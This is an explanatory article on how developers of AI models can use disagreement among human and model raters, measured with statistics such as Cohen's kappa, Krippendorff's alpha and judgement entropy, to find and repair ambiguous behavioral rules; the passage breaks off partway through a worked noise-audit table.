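# Using rater disagreement to find and repair ambiguous behavioral rules

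## What is a rule-violation judgement, and why do raters disagree about it?

Companies that build AI models write behavioral rules, which state what a model's responses must or must not do. A rule may stand alone or belong to a longer document, which developers call a model specification or a constitution. A rater, either a human or a machine, reads a response and decides whether it breaks the rule. This decision is a rule-violation judgement, and its recorded result, usually a yes or a no, is a violation label.

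Raters often disagree, and even two careful people can give opposite labels to the same response under the same rule. The developer then has to work out why. One rater may have misread the response, or both may have read everything correctly and the rule leaves the matter open. In the second case, better wording might resolve the disagreement. Social scientists have long revised their coding manuals when coders disagreed. The stakes are a little different with AI models, because developers use the labels to train the model.

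### From a written rule to a trained model

Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind built in 2022, is old by now, but its makers published each step of their process. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, broke the general aims of helpful, correct and harmless conversation into 23 short rules. Some are fairly plain, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Others are harder to interpret, such as the rule against microaggressions, which it describes as "statements that in subtle ways communicate some sort of bias" against historically marginalised groups. The team drew on published work about harmful language for the harm rules, and consulted an in-house legal expert for the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. They kept every rule short enough to understand without other context, since a rater would see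 different rules in different dialogues. As a result, raters got only a sentence or two of whatever the drafters and the legal expert knew about what counts as a violation.

Paid raters then received one rule and tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, a task Glaese and colleagues call adversarial probing. Afterwards the same person rated whether Sparrow had broken the rule, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" through "unsure" to "definitely follow". The team discarded the "unsure" ratings and collapsed the other four into break or follow. Naming a rule affected what raters looked for, since those given only the general task of eliciting harm seldom thought of financial advice, even though their instructions listed it as an example. The team collected 14,576 probing dialogues, and the rule on financial advice received about a thousand ratings.

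These labels trained a reward model, which scores responses so that the scores can train another model. The input to DeepMind's reward model is a fixed template containing the dialogue and a yes-or-no question about whether Sparrow followed the rule, with the rule's text included. Training raises the probability of the answer the human rater gave. The model outputs r(x, y), the estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that dialogue x broke rule y. Because the rule is part of the input, one classifier can serve all the rules. It also learned from less data than a classifier that only sorted dialogues into safe and unsafe.

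In the last step, Sparrow generates conversations and receives a reward for each statement. The reward is the sum of a predicted human preference score and the average of the scores on the individual rules, minus penalties for length and bad formatting. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model toward statements that earn more reward. The finished system broke the targeted rule in 8% of probing conversations. Raters also judged those violations, so an unclear rule makes the test less reliable, as well as the training.

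Suppose such a classifier is trained on many responses of the same kind, and raters label a fraction q of them violations. If p is the classifier's estimate, the usual training loss on these cases is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = q. With an even split, the classifier settles at 0.5. If half the raters thought the rule forbade such responses and half thought it allowed them, an estimate of 0.5 fits neither reading, and the model in training gets half a penalty for something the developer wanted either to forbid or to permit.

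Glaese and colleagues recruited raters who were native English speakers with at least an undergraduate degree, and gave them a tutorial with worked answers. For the rule-rating task, they used only data from people who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. The raters still disagreed. According to the paper, this was because they often lacked knowledge or context, and because "some of the requirements of good behavior are ambiguous or under-specified."

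In a separate exercise, two raters independently judged each of 1,078 dialogues against each rule. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Alpha was 0.53 for whether a dialogue had broken any of the specific harm rules, and 0.37 on the same dialogues for the catch-all rule "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". The 0.53 probably overstates agreement on the specific rules, since two raters can agree that a dialogue broke one of them but disagree about which. A narrower topic does not by itself produce agreement. When rules were compared individually, agreement was low for "no microaggressions" and middling for "general harm", even though the microaggression rule covers far less. The researchers suggest better rater instructions, training, and interactive methods such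 as debate as possible remedies. They do not list rewording the rule, though better instructions come close to that.

Sparrow's usual procedure did not include this second round of judging. A developer who collects only one verdict per case never sees raters disagree. When the team used the doubly judged dialogues to compare classifiers, they counted a rule as broken if either rater thought so. Like discarding the "unsure" ratings, this is a reasonable way to get a usable training label, but it also removes the evidence that a rule is unclear.

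Since 2022, language models have taken over much of this labelling. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which a model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Its choices become training data. Models also check whether trained models follow the rules. *SpecEval* (2025) used model judges to audit 16 models against their developers' published rules, including one about regulated advice. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which GPT-5 Thinking reads the company's Model Spec, a conversation and a short rubric for that conversation, then scores compliance from 1 to 7. The evaluation takes five scores and counts a median of 6 or 7 as compliant.

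A model judge does not get bored, but it works from the same text. Taking the median of its five scores for one response would have little point if they always matched. Guo and Wolfe also write that "Theoretically, the spec is sufficient" without the rubrics, but that in practice the rubrics make the grading more accurate. Either the specification leaves some verdicts open or the judge has trouble reaching them from the text alone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges the first problem, listing ambiguities where "different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior" among the reasons for revising the specification.

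### Four ways a rule can leave the verdict open

Sparrow's list includes the rule "Do not offer financial advice", followed in brackets by "But it is ok to answer general questions about investment." Suppose a user asks about saving and the model responds, "For most people in their thirties, an index fund beats picking shares." (An index fund holds the shares in a market index, so its owner does not have to choose among companies.) Did the response break the rule?

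One rater marks the response as a violation because it tells people where to put their money, which is advice. Another marks it as compliant because it talks about most people rather than this user, and the bracket in the rule allows general statements about investment. They disagree because the rule is underspecified, meaning that it leaves verdicts open, and not because either rater was careless. A rule can be underspecified in several ways.

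The index-fund response is a case of ambiguity, meaning that the rule's wording has two or more distinct readings that give different verdicts. The response is fine if "advice" means a recommendation fitted to one person's situation, but it is a violation if "advice" means any statement that favors one investment over another. He and colleagues give the example of a model that applies the principle "minimize harm" and may count only physical injury as harm, or may include emotional and reputational harm, and may switch between the two readings unpredictably. They also report a dialogue in which GPT-4 played an elevator that had to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot may not let a human come to harm. Told of a deadly virus outside, the model locked a couple in the elevator to keep them safe. It later let them out under the same law, reasoning that keeping them in risked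 more harm than good.

Vagueness remains after the developer has picked a reading. A wording is vague when it has one reading but no sharp boundary, so that borderline cases have no settled verdict. Suppose everyone now agrees that advice is a recommendation fitted to one person's situation. The user has mentioned renting a flat and having a steady job, and the response becomes: "For people in their thirties who rent and have steady pay, an index fund beats picking shares." A response based on an age bracket alone would hardly seem fitted to the user, while one that took in the user's salary, debts and pension surely would be. This response falls between the two, and the agreed reading does not fix where the verdict changes. Some principles are vague in nearly every case, such as the constitutional principles He and colleagues found that require a model to choose the "most worthwhile" or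 "most acceptable" response.

Raters may also disagree about a statement on a slightly different topic: "For most people in their thirties, overpaying the mortgage beats keeping cash in a savings account." The bracket in Sparrow's rule permits general questions about investment but does not mention borrowing. A strict rater may reason that the drafters listed what they meant to allow, which excludes general talk about mortgages, while a lenient rater may allow it by analogy with investment. This is a gap, a kind of case the rule doesn't address, so both raters have to use their own judgement.

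In a rule conflict, obeying one rule means breaking another. Sparrow also had a rule that it "must clearly address the queries from the user". If the user writes, "I'm 34 and I have £5,000. Index fund or shares? Just pick one," then "Index fund" answers the query but gives financial advice, while a polite refusal avoids giving advice but leaves the query unanswered. Such conflicts can stay hidden when raters judge one rule at a time, as Sparrow's did. The raters might all agree that "Index fund" breaks the advice rule and follows the query rule. The conflict appears only when someone needs a single overall verdict, or when the training reward settles it by averaging the rule scores. OpenAI's Model Spec tries to resolve conflicts in advance by giving every instruction a level of authority, with higher levels overriding lower ones.

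Some cases could fit more than one of these kinds. The mortgage case, for example, could be treated as only an ambiguity in the word "investment", since paying off a debt early is a way of putting money to work. Writers also use the terms differently. He et al. use "interpretive ambiguity" for rules that are vague or contradict one another, as well as for those with competing readings. The narrower terms are worth keeping because the repairs differ. An ambiguous rule needs someone to choose a reading, a vague one needs a cutoff (possibly an arbitrary one), a gap needs new text, and a conflict needs an order of priority. Sometimes a developer leaves a rule open on purpose because they want the rater to use discretion.

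### Causes that lie outside the rule

Raters would still disagree even if a rule were perfectly clear. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications on labelling quality and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. It traces labelling problems to five sources: ambiguity (any case where the instructions do not contain enough information), impossibility (the item itself does not contain enough), error, subjectivity, and the identity of the rater, as when a model fills in a survey meant to collect human preferences.

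Simple mistakes are the most familiar source of disagreement. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees attributed errors to fatigue and to shortcuts such as judging by keywords. A tired rater might see the words "index fund" and mark a violation without reading the rest. Experts make mistakes too. The Sparrow paper reproduces its authors' discussion of a dialogue in which a user asks for help finding a boyfriend, and then for someone kind and caring like Sparrow. Sparrow replies that it cannot feel love and is "clearly not a male". One author thought the reply assumed that the user was a woman, but agreed that it did not when a colleague pointed this out. Somebody else then noticed that Sparrow had never made clear that it has no gender. The authors had written the rules themselves, and rewording them would not have prevented the first misreading.

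Attentive raters can also disagree because they lack knowledge or context. Whether the index-fund response counts as personal advice depends partly on what came before it. If the user had just described their age and savings and asked what to do, "most people in their thirties" effectively means "you". A rater who sees only the response has to guess whether that happened. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, where nobody can tell whether a text is hate speech without knowing who wrote it. A rater who has never heard of an index fund may also not be able to tell a recommendation from a textbook explanation. The remedy in such cases is to show more of the conversation or find a rater who knows the subject, since editing the rule would not supply what the rater is missing.

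Raters also differ in strictness. Two raters may interpret "advice" the same way and agree that a response is borderline, yet one marks "probably break" on Sparrow's scale and the other "probably follow". These answers are only two steps apart on the five-point scale, but they contradict each other once the developer collapses it to "break" and "follow". *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of research on labelling toxic comments, lists differences between raters as one of its four main categories, alongside problems in the text, unclear task descriptions and true randomness. Strictness affects judgements most where the rule is vague, so a sharper boundary would reduce its effect.

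Raters also disagree because their values differ. One rater lets the index-fund response pass because they believe adults deserve straight answers about money, while another, who has watched a relative lose their savings, marks it as a violation. Both may understand the rule in the same way and still apply it differently. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions or a better set of categories for subjectivity, as they do for ambiguity, which suggests that instructions can partly limit the influence of values, even though they don't remove the values themselves.

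It is hard to say in general how much disagreement each cause produces, but the labelling of toxic comments provides some evidence. In *ToxiREX* (2026), the share of comments on which raters chose exactly the same answers ranged from 34% to 82%, depending on the question. After the researchers corrected errors and set aside differences between compatible answers, which raters accepted as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective: raters understood the comment differently but recognized the other interpretation as valid. An earlier study by Sandri and colleagues, summarized in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), also found that subjectivity was the main source of disagreement about offensive language. In such data, then, much of the initial disagreement comes from errors or compatible answers, and unclear instructions need not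 account for most of the rest. These proportions may not hold for rules about a chatbot's behavior, because people react to insults in very different ways, and a rule like "Do not pretend to have a body" gives them much less to react to.

Developers can also make the opposite mistake and blame the raters for all disagreement. Harvey and colleagues cite research from 2025 that found that managers of labelling projects often treat all low agreement as rater error, reject many raters' work and refuse to pay for it. This is unfair, and it does not work if the instructions were the problem, because the next raters will get the same instructions.

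### Asking for one standard or for many opinions

Whether raters should agree depends on what the developer wants from their labels. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labelling on this basis. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply the one standard set out in the guidelines, whatever they think of it. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, much as they would in a survey.

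Disagreement counts against a rule only when the labelling is prescriptive, meaning that raters are asked to apply the rule rather than give their own opinion. Suppose a developer asks ten people whether the index-fund response broke the rule on financial advice, and they split six to four. Either some of them misapplied the rule or the rule does not settle the case. If the developer had asked whether they personally found the response too pushy, the same split would show only that their opinions differ, not that the rule needs repair.

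Röttger and colleagues showed how much the request matters with an experiment on hate speech. They randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20, and all the groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, posts on which earlier raters had split two to one. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, and had detailed guidelines to consult. The third group answered the same question as the second, but with only a one-sentence definition, which required the post to be abusive and to target a protected group or someone for belonging to one. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance.

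| What the raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their own feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A question about criteria, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters with detailed guidelines agreed far more than the others did. Those with the one-sentence definition agreed no better than those who reported their feelings, and these two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views, even when asked to apply criteria. However, the researchers told only the group with detailed guidelines to disregard personal feelings, so the guidelines may not account for all of that group's agreement.

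This ought to worry anyone who writes short rules for AI models. Sparrow's rules were deliberately only a sentence or two long, and raters were asked a prescriptive question, whether the model had followed the rule. Judging by the hate-speech result, some of them probably answered from personal opinion. The comparison is imperfect, because Sparrow's raters had practised with worked examples and the posts in the experiment were unusually contentious. Still, one of Sparrow's rules forbids statements that "can be perceived as sexually aggressive", and the catch-all rule forbids those that "could be considered harmful". Neither specifies whose perception or opinion counts, so raters can hardly apply them without consulting their own reactions, which makes the question partly descriptive.

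Sparrow's makers also collected labels that really were descriptive. In a separate task, raters simply chose the response they thought best. Alpha was 0.44 for these choices in a comparison of three models, and 0.37 for the general harm rule. The tasks and material differed, so the gap between these figures means little, but the raters do not seem to have agreed any better about harm than about which response they preferred. Low agreement on a rule, unlike low agreement on preferences, might be a reason to rewrite the rule.

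The word "might" is needed because prescriptive labelling narrows the possible explanations for disagreement without identifying one. Röttger and colleagues describe disagreement under prescriptive labelling as "a call to action", which may involve the raters or the guidelines. They add that nobody can write guidelines that cover every case, and that implicit biases may persist even where the guidance is explicit. OpenAI's procedure for checking its rubrics allows for a similar uncertainty. Guo and Wolfe report that when a rubric's verdict on a test response does not match the human label, researchers review the case by hand to find out whether the error lies in the rubric, the model judge's interpretation of it, or the human label.

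A label does not record the reason behind it. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) ran a small study of this in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, with four raters, 200 sentences from news articles and 12 guidelines for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Two raters assigned labels in the ordinary way. Both said they relied more on their own criteria as the study went on and consulted the guidelines mainly for hard sentences. The other two had to name the guidelines that applied to each sentence, and the researchers derived the labels from their choices. These two chose different guidelines in 115 cases, but the resulting labels matched in 66 of them. Ordinary labels would have hidden the difference in those 66 cases. In the other 49, they would have shown that the raters disagreed, but not whether a guideline was unclear or a rater had misread it.

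## How is disagreement about a rule measured?

Labels show how often raters disagree and about which responses, even when the raters give no reasons. The frequency of disagreement helps a developer pick the rules that most need attention, and the disputed responses give the drafters concrete cases to discuss. Statistics that suit one of these uses are often poor for the other. Kappa and alpha summarize a whole set of labels in one number, so they can help rank rules, but they do not identify which responses are disputed. Entropy can be calculated for a single response.

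### Agreement over a whole set of responses

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of responses to which two raters gave the same label. With a larger panel, it is the share of rater pairs that match, averaged over the responses. If n raters judge a response and v of them call it a violation, the matching share is

[v(v − 1) + (n − v)(n − v − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

Raw agreement is easy to understand, but raters who never read the responses would also agree fairly often. Two people who each call a random 6% of responses violations will agree on about 89% of them. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

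κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

In the formula for kappa, Po is the raw agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If one rater labels a share p₁ of the responses as violations and the other labels a share p₂, then Pe = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Like alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

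Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of raters. It pools everyone's labels into a single violation rate p, so that Pe = p² + (1 − p)². This suits panels whose members change from one response to the next, as long as every response gets the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De,

where Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha tolerates missing labels, and it can count some disagreements as larger than others. On Sparrow's five-point scale, for example, "definitely break" against "definitely follow" could count for more than "probably break" against "unsure".

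Alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly equal for yes-or-no labels with none missing, so a developer can report either. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the exact relation for N responses and R raters, α = κ + (1 − κ)/(NR). With 100 responses, three raters and a kappa of 0.6, the two differ by about 0.001. Papers on model judges also often list Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlation coefficients, but these are all equal on yes-or-no data, so reporting all three adds no evidence.

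### Rules that are rarely broken

Suppose two raters label 100 responses under Sparrow's rule on financial advice, and another 100 under its rule against threats. Each time they agree on 90 responses, and each rater is the stricter one in five of the ten splits. (These numbers are invented.)

| Rule | Both "violated" | Both "not violated" | Split | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
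| Financial advice | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Threats | 1 | 89 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.8872 | 0.11 |

Under the advice rule, each rater marks 50 violations, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. Under the threat rule, each rater marks only six, so chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.8872 and kappa is 0.0128/0.1128, or about 0.11. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reproduces a popular verbal scale from 1977 on which 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and 0.11 is "slight". A developer who relied on that scale would rewrite the threat rule and leave the advice rule alone.

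A low kappa can occur even when a rule is clear. For example, two tired raters might each mislabel a random 5% of responses under a perfectly clear rule. If half the responses are violations, the raters agree on 90.5% of responses and kappa is 0.81. If only 1% are violations, they still agree on 90.5%, but kappa falls to 0.14, even though the rule is just as clear and the raters are just as careful. Kappa falls because about 84% of the "violated" labels are now errors, and the two raters seldom mislabel the same response.

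Kappa is also unstable when violations are rare. If both raters had passed the one response they both called a threat, kappa would have been −0.05. If they had both called three responses threats instead of one, and still split on ten, it would have been 0.32.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found the same pattern in real labels. Six model judges answered yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's responses, including whether the chatbot had refused the request. For English requests that sought regulated advice or automated decisions, the judges' refusal verdicts matched 99.8% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.40. The chatbot had refused almost none of these requests, which left very few positive cases to agree on. For requests involving violence and other overt harms, the verdicts matched 95.5% of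 the time, but alpha was 0.90. One judge gave the same refusal verdict to every response to the advice and decision requests in all six languages, so its expected disagreement is zero and its alpha across languages is undefined.

A low alpha can still reflect a real difference. The English verdicts on whether the advice responses were safe matched 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, and the other judges did not. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting raw and corrected agreement together, which seems right because either one alone would be misleading for some of their data.

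Some statisticians prefer coefficients that are less sensitive to rarity, but no formula can make up for a lack of violations in the sample. Gwet's AC1, for example, sets the expected agreement at 2p(1 − p) and gives the threat rule 0.89. It would also give 0.89 if the raters had split on the same ten responses and never agreed that a response contained a threat.

The developer can raise the share of violations in the sample by over-sampling responses that look suspicious. In the example of the tired raters, raising the share of true violations from 1% to about 17% lifts kappa from 0.14 to 0.70, even though the rule and the raters stay the same. A kappa from such a sample therefore can't be compared with one from random traffic, and anyone who reports it should describe how they chose the responses.

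In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) sampled 200 conversations that Cisco's moderation system flagged as suspect and 1,000 that it classed as clearly harmless for each category of harmful content. Because this over-represents suspect conversations, they weighted the two groups by how common the category is in ordinary traffic (0.88% for harassment). Suppose two judges labeling harassment disagree on 40 of the suspect conversations and one of the harmless ones. They disagree on 34 per 1,000 conversations in the sample, but just under 3 per 1,000 after weighting. The weighted figure estimates how often the judges would disagree in everyday use, while the enriched sample gives the drafters more disputed cases to read.

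The weighting makes the result sensitive to single disagreements among the harmless conversations. In this example, each one adds about 1 per 1,000 to the result, as much as about 22 disagreements among the suspected conversations. This is probably why some of Berlin and Swanda's margins of error are larger than the estimates themselves, as in 1.4 ± 2.2 disagreements per 1,000 for one pair of models on non-violent crime.

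Kappa also doesn't show which rater is stricter. If the same rater had called all ten disputed responses threats, Cohen's kappa would have risen slightly, to 0.15, even though the raters would have differed systematically. Fleiss' kappa would have stayed at 0.11 because it pools their labels. Rao and Callison-Burch advise publishing the table of counts alongside any coefficient. Here, the table would show that the same rater had chosen "threat" in every disagreement.

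### Ranking rules

Researchers who want to rank rules often use uncorrected measures. He and colleagues had five models judge 1,000 conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published constitution. They counted how often at least one model disagreed with the rest. This happened in more than half the conversations for 20 of the rules, and in over 85% for the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) split scoring guides into separate clauses and ranked the clauses by the share of judge pairs that gave different verdicts.

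Raw disagreement, which isn't corrected for chance, can hide a muddled rule that seldom applies. Suppose a rule is relevant to only 2% of the sampled responses, and raters divide evenly on every one of them. If they agree about everything else, only about 1% of rater pairs will differ, and the rule will look like one of the clearest in the document. Kappa errs in the opposite direction, so a developer who ranks rules by it may waste time on clear ones that are seldom broken. The best protection is probably to give each rule its own sample, with a similar proportion of suspected violations in each, and to look at both measures.

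Pooling the rules is also a bad idea. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a scoring guide with one easy criterion (met by 80% of items, kappa 0.9) and one hard criterion (met by 5%, kappa 0.2). Putting all the decisions into one table gives a kappa of about 0.85, while averaging the two separate kappas gives 0.55. A drafter could not tell from either number that the hard criterion needs work.

### Finding the contested responses

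Once a developer has chosen a rule, judgement entropy can sort its responses by how evenly the raters split. If a share p of the raters call a response a violation, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

with 0 log₂ 0 counted as zero. A unanimous response scores 0 and an even split scores 1. With five raters, a 4–1 split gives −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits, and a 3–2 split gives 0.97 bits, the most that five raters can produce.

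A 3–2 split is much stronger evidence of ambiguity than a 4–1 split, though their entropies are close (0.97 and 0.72). If the five tired raters each have a 5% chance of mislabelling a clear case, at least one will slip on about 23% of clear cases, which is enough to produce a 4–1 split. Two or more will slip on only about 2%. A developer can therefore avoid reading most of these slips by starting with the 3–2 splits instead of reviewing every response with some dissent.

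He and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.9 bits to select contested conversations for rule revision. For this step, the panel was a single model prompted with 12 different strategies for interpreting rules. With 12 verdicts, the cutoff admits splits of 8–4, 7–5 and 6–6 but excludes 9–3, which scores 0.81. With five raters, the same cutoff would admit only 3–2, so a cutoff needs to be read together with the size of the panel.

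### How many raters are enough?

Small panels can miss ambiguity because raters may agree by chance. Suppose each rater is equally likely to say yes or no when asked whether a response violates a rule. If they judge independently, two raters will agree 50% of the time. Three will all say yes with probability 1/8 and all say no with probability 1/8, so they will be unanimous 25% of the time. Five will be unanimous 6.25% of the time. Ambiguity is easier to miss when raters lean toward one answer. If each rater has an 80% chance of calling the response a violation, the chance of a unanimous verdict is 52% with three raters and 33% with five.

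Differences in panel size also distort comparisons between rules. When raters are equally likely to judge a response either way, the true entropy is 1 bit, but the average measured entropy is about 0.69 bits with three raters and 0.83 with five. The share of responses with any dissent also rises with panel size. The share of rater pairs that disagree stays the same on average, so it is the safer measure when some rules had more raters than others.

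*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) used hundreds of language-model raters to screen interviews for depression. Among raters that met a minimum standard of accuracy, two drawn at random disagreed on 40% of the participants. With ten raters, the share of participants on whom there was any disagreement rose to 94%.

Estimates of the ideal panel size vary. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of polarized opinions, found little improvement in its estimates beyond about 20 raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number for statistical tests on one dataset was 40, or 100 when the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items. Both studies were designed to measure how opinion is distributed. A developer who only wants to find out whether a rule is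 unclear needs fewer raters, because they don't have to catch every contested response. If a sample contains 40 responses that raters are equally likely to judge either way, three raters will split on about 30 of them, which is enough to start a discussion. Extra raters are most useful on responses where the first raters have already split.

All these probabilities assume that the raters judge independently. Five calls to one model certainly don't meet that assumption, and different models may not either. Berlin and Swanda used models from different vendors because models from one family share biases, which makes their agreement weak evidence that a definition is clear. Han and Kim's three Claude judges agreed with one another more than three small models from different companies did, but the cause is uncertain because the Claude models also differed in size.

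### What the raters are allowed to answer

A yes-or-no question forces raters to choose one answer even when they think both are defensible. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate three sources of variation in such answers: real differences in interpretation, errors, and the way raters choose when they find more than one answer reasonable. Suppose 60% of raters think the index-fund response could reasonably be judged either way, and the other 40% think it is plainly allowed. If the first group chooses each answer half the time, 30% of all labels will be "violated" and the entropy will be 0.88 bits. If that group chooses "violated" only one time in ten, 6% of all labels will be "violated" and the entropy will be 0.33 bits. Each rater's interpretation of the rule is the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues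 suggest asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option that they must use when both answers seem reasonable.

The developer then has to decide what to do with the extra answers. Rao and Callison-Burch work through 100 invented items on which a human and a model could each answer "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess":

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items counted | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
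|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the item out | 70 | 0.714 | 0.416 |
| Count it as "unmet" | 100 | 0.700 | 0.394 |
| Keep it as a third answer | 100 | 0.600 | 0.370 |

Leaving out the items marked "cannot assess" is the worst choice for a developer looking for unclear rules, even though it gives the best-looking result. Rao and Callison-Burch observe that human raters typically give this answer when the criterion is ambiguous for the item. The developer would discard 30 items that may be the most informative in the set, and should at least report the share of such answers next to the coefficient.

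"Not applicable" needs separate treatment from "unsure", because a rater who chooses "not applicable" may be quite certain that the rule does not cover the case. Han and Kim excluded these verdicts when they ranked clauses, which is sensible if everyone agrees that a clause is irrelevant. But if one rater says that the financial-advice rule doesn't apply to a remark about mortgages and another marks a violation, they disagree about the rule's scope, and excluding the pair would hide a possible gap.

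### One rule at a time, and the same rater twice

Raters who judge several rules together may treat them as alternatives. Berlin and Swanda gave four people detailed definitions of several harm categories and asked for a separate yes or no on each. The annotators often marked one category for a conversation and missed others that also applied. They split two to two on whether a request for an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs was harassment. Berlin and Swanda think the two who said no had probably filed it as hate speech. The harassment definition covered the request, so the split came from how people handled the task. Asking about one rule at a time avoids this problem, but it takes longer and can hide conflicts between rules.

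Having the same rater judge a response twice shows how much verdicts vary even when the rater stays the same. Han and Kim ran each AI judge three times on part of their data. On yes-or-no criteria for medical conversations, the share of repeated verdicts that differed ranged from zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 8.6% for GPT-6 Luna. If two judges disagree about as often as each disagrees with itself, there is little reason to think they interpret the rule differently. However, perfectly consistent verdicts don't prove that a rule is clear. Han and Kim ran Haiku at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so it may have repeated the same guess each time.

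Vishnubhotla and colleagues made the test harder by rewording the responses between judgements. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave reworded advice the same safety verdict only 78% of the time. But some rewordings made a recommendation more enthusiastic or more hedged, and a judge could reasonably judge those versions differently.

### How certain is the figure?

An agreement figure from one sample needs a confidence interval, which analysts usually calculate with the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the original data, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate alpha, repeat the process thousands of times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

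The analyst should draw whole conversations rather than single labels. If a conversation has ten labelled responses and a rater misunderstood the user's first message, all ten labels may be wrong for the same reason. Treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow, as Rao and Callison-Burch warn. To compare two wordings of a rule, the analyst should also keep both sets of labels for each conversation together in every draw. Han and Kim did this with 10,000 draws and decided in advance that a change in alpha of less than 0.05 would not count as an effect.

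Many pilot studies are too small to detect a change of that size. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) compared rater agreement on two groups of 50 items and calculated that only a difference of about 0.20 or more in Fleiss' kappa could be distinguished from noise. A developer who tests a new wording on 50 responses and sees kappa rise from 0.50 to 0.60 therefore can't tell whether the wording helped.

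## Which patterns of disagreement point to the rule and not the rater?

A low kappa shows that raters disagree when applying a rule, but either an unclear rule or careless raters can cause it. To tell these causes apart, a developer has to find out who disagrees, about which responses, and whether the same people would disagree again if they repeated the task. Ordinary labelling seldom provides this data, which requires several raters to judge the same responses and some of them to judge a response twice.

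### Strict raters, hard cases and bad days

In *Noise* (2021), a book about unwanted variation in professional judgement, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein propose a noise audit. Several judges decide the same cases, and the auditor puts their decisions in a grid with one row per judge and one column per case. Any variation within a column is noise, because everyone in it judged the same case.

Some judges are simply stricter than others, which the book calls level noise. Whatever level noise doesn't explain is pattern noise. For example, a magistrate who is harsh in general may be lenient toward white-collar defendants. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, which comes from passing conditions such as fatigue and makes one judge decide the same case differently on different days. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies these ideas to radiotherapy, gives the relation

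system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

For violation labels, a developer can code "violated" as 1 and "not violated" as 0. System noise² is then the variance of the labels on one response, averaged over all responses. Level noise² is the variance of the raters' overall violation rates, and pattern noise² is system noise² minus level noise². The developer should compare labels only within a response. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, point out that a definition of pattern noise based on how the average label varies between cases gives 0.49 even when everyone agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not.

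Suppose five raters judge ten responses under Sparrow's rule on financial advice. Two of the responses recommend a purchase to a particular user, four make general recommendations like the index-fund remark, and four only explain terms. The cells give the number of responses each rater marked as violations. (All the numbers are invented.) In the first panel, rater E is strict:

| Kind of response | A | B | C | D | E | Split responses |
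|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal recommendation (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| General recommendation (4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Explanation of terms (4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

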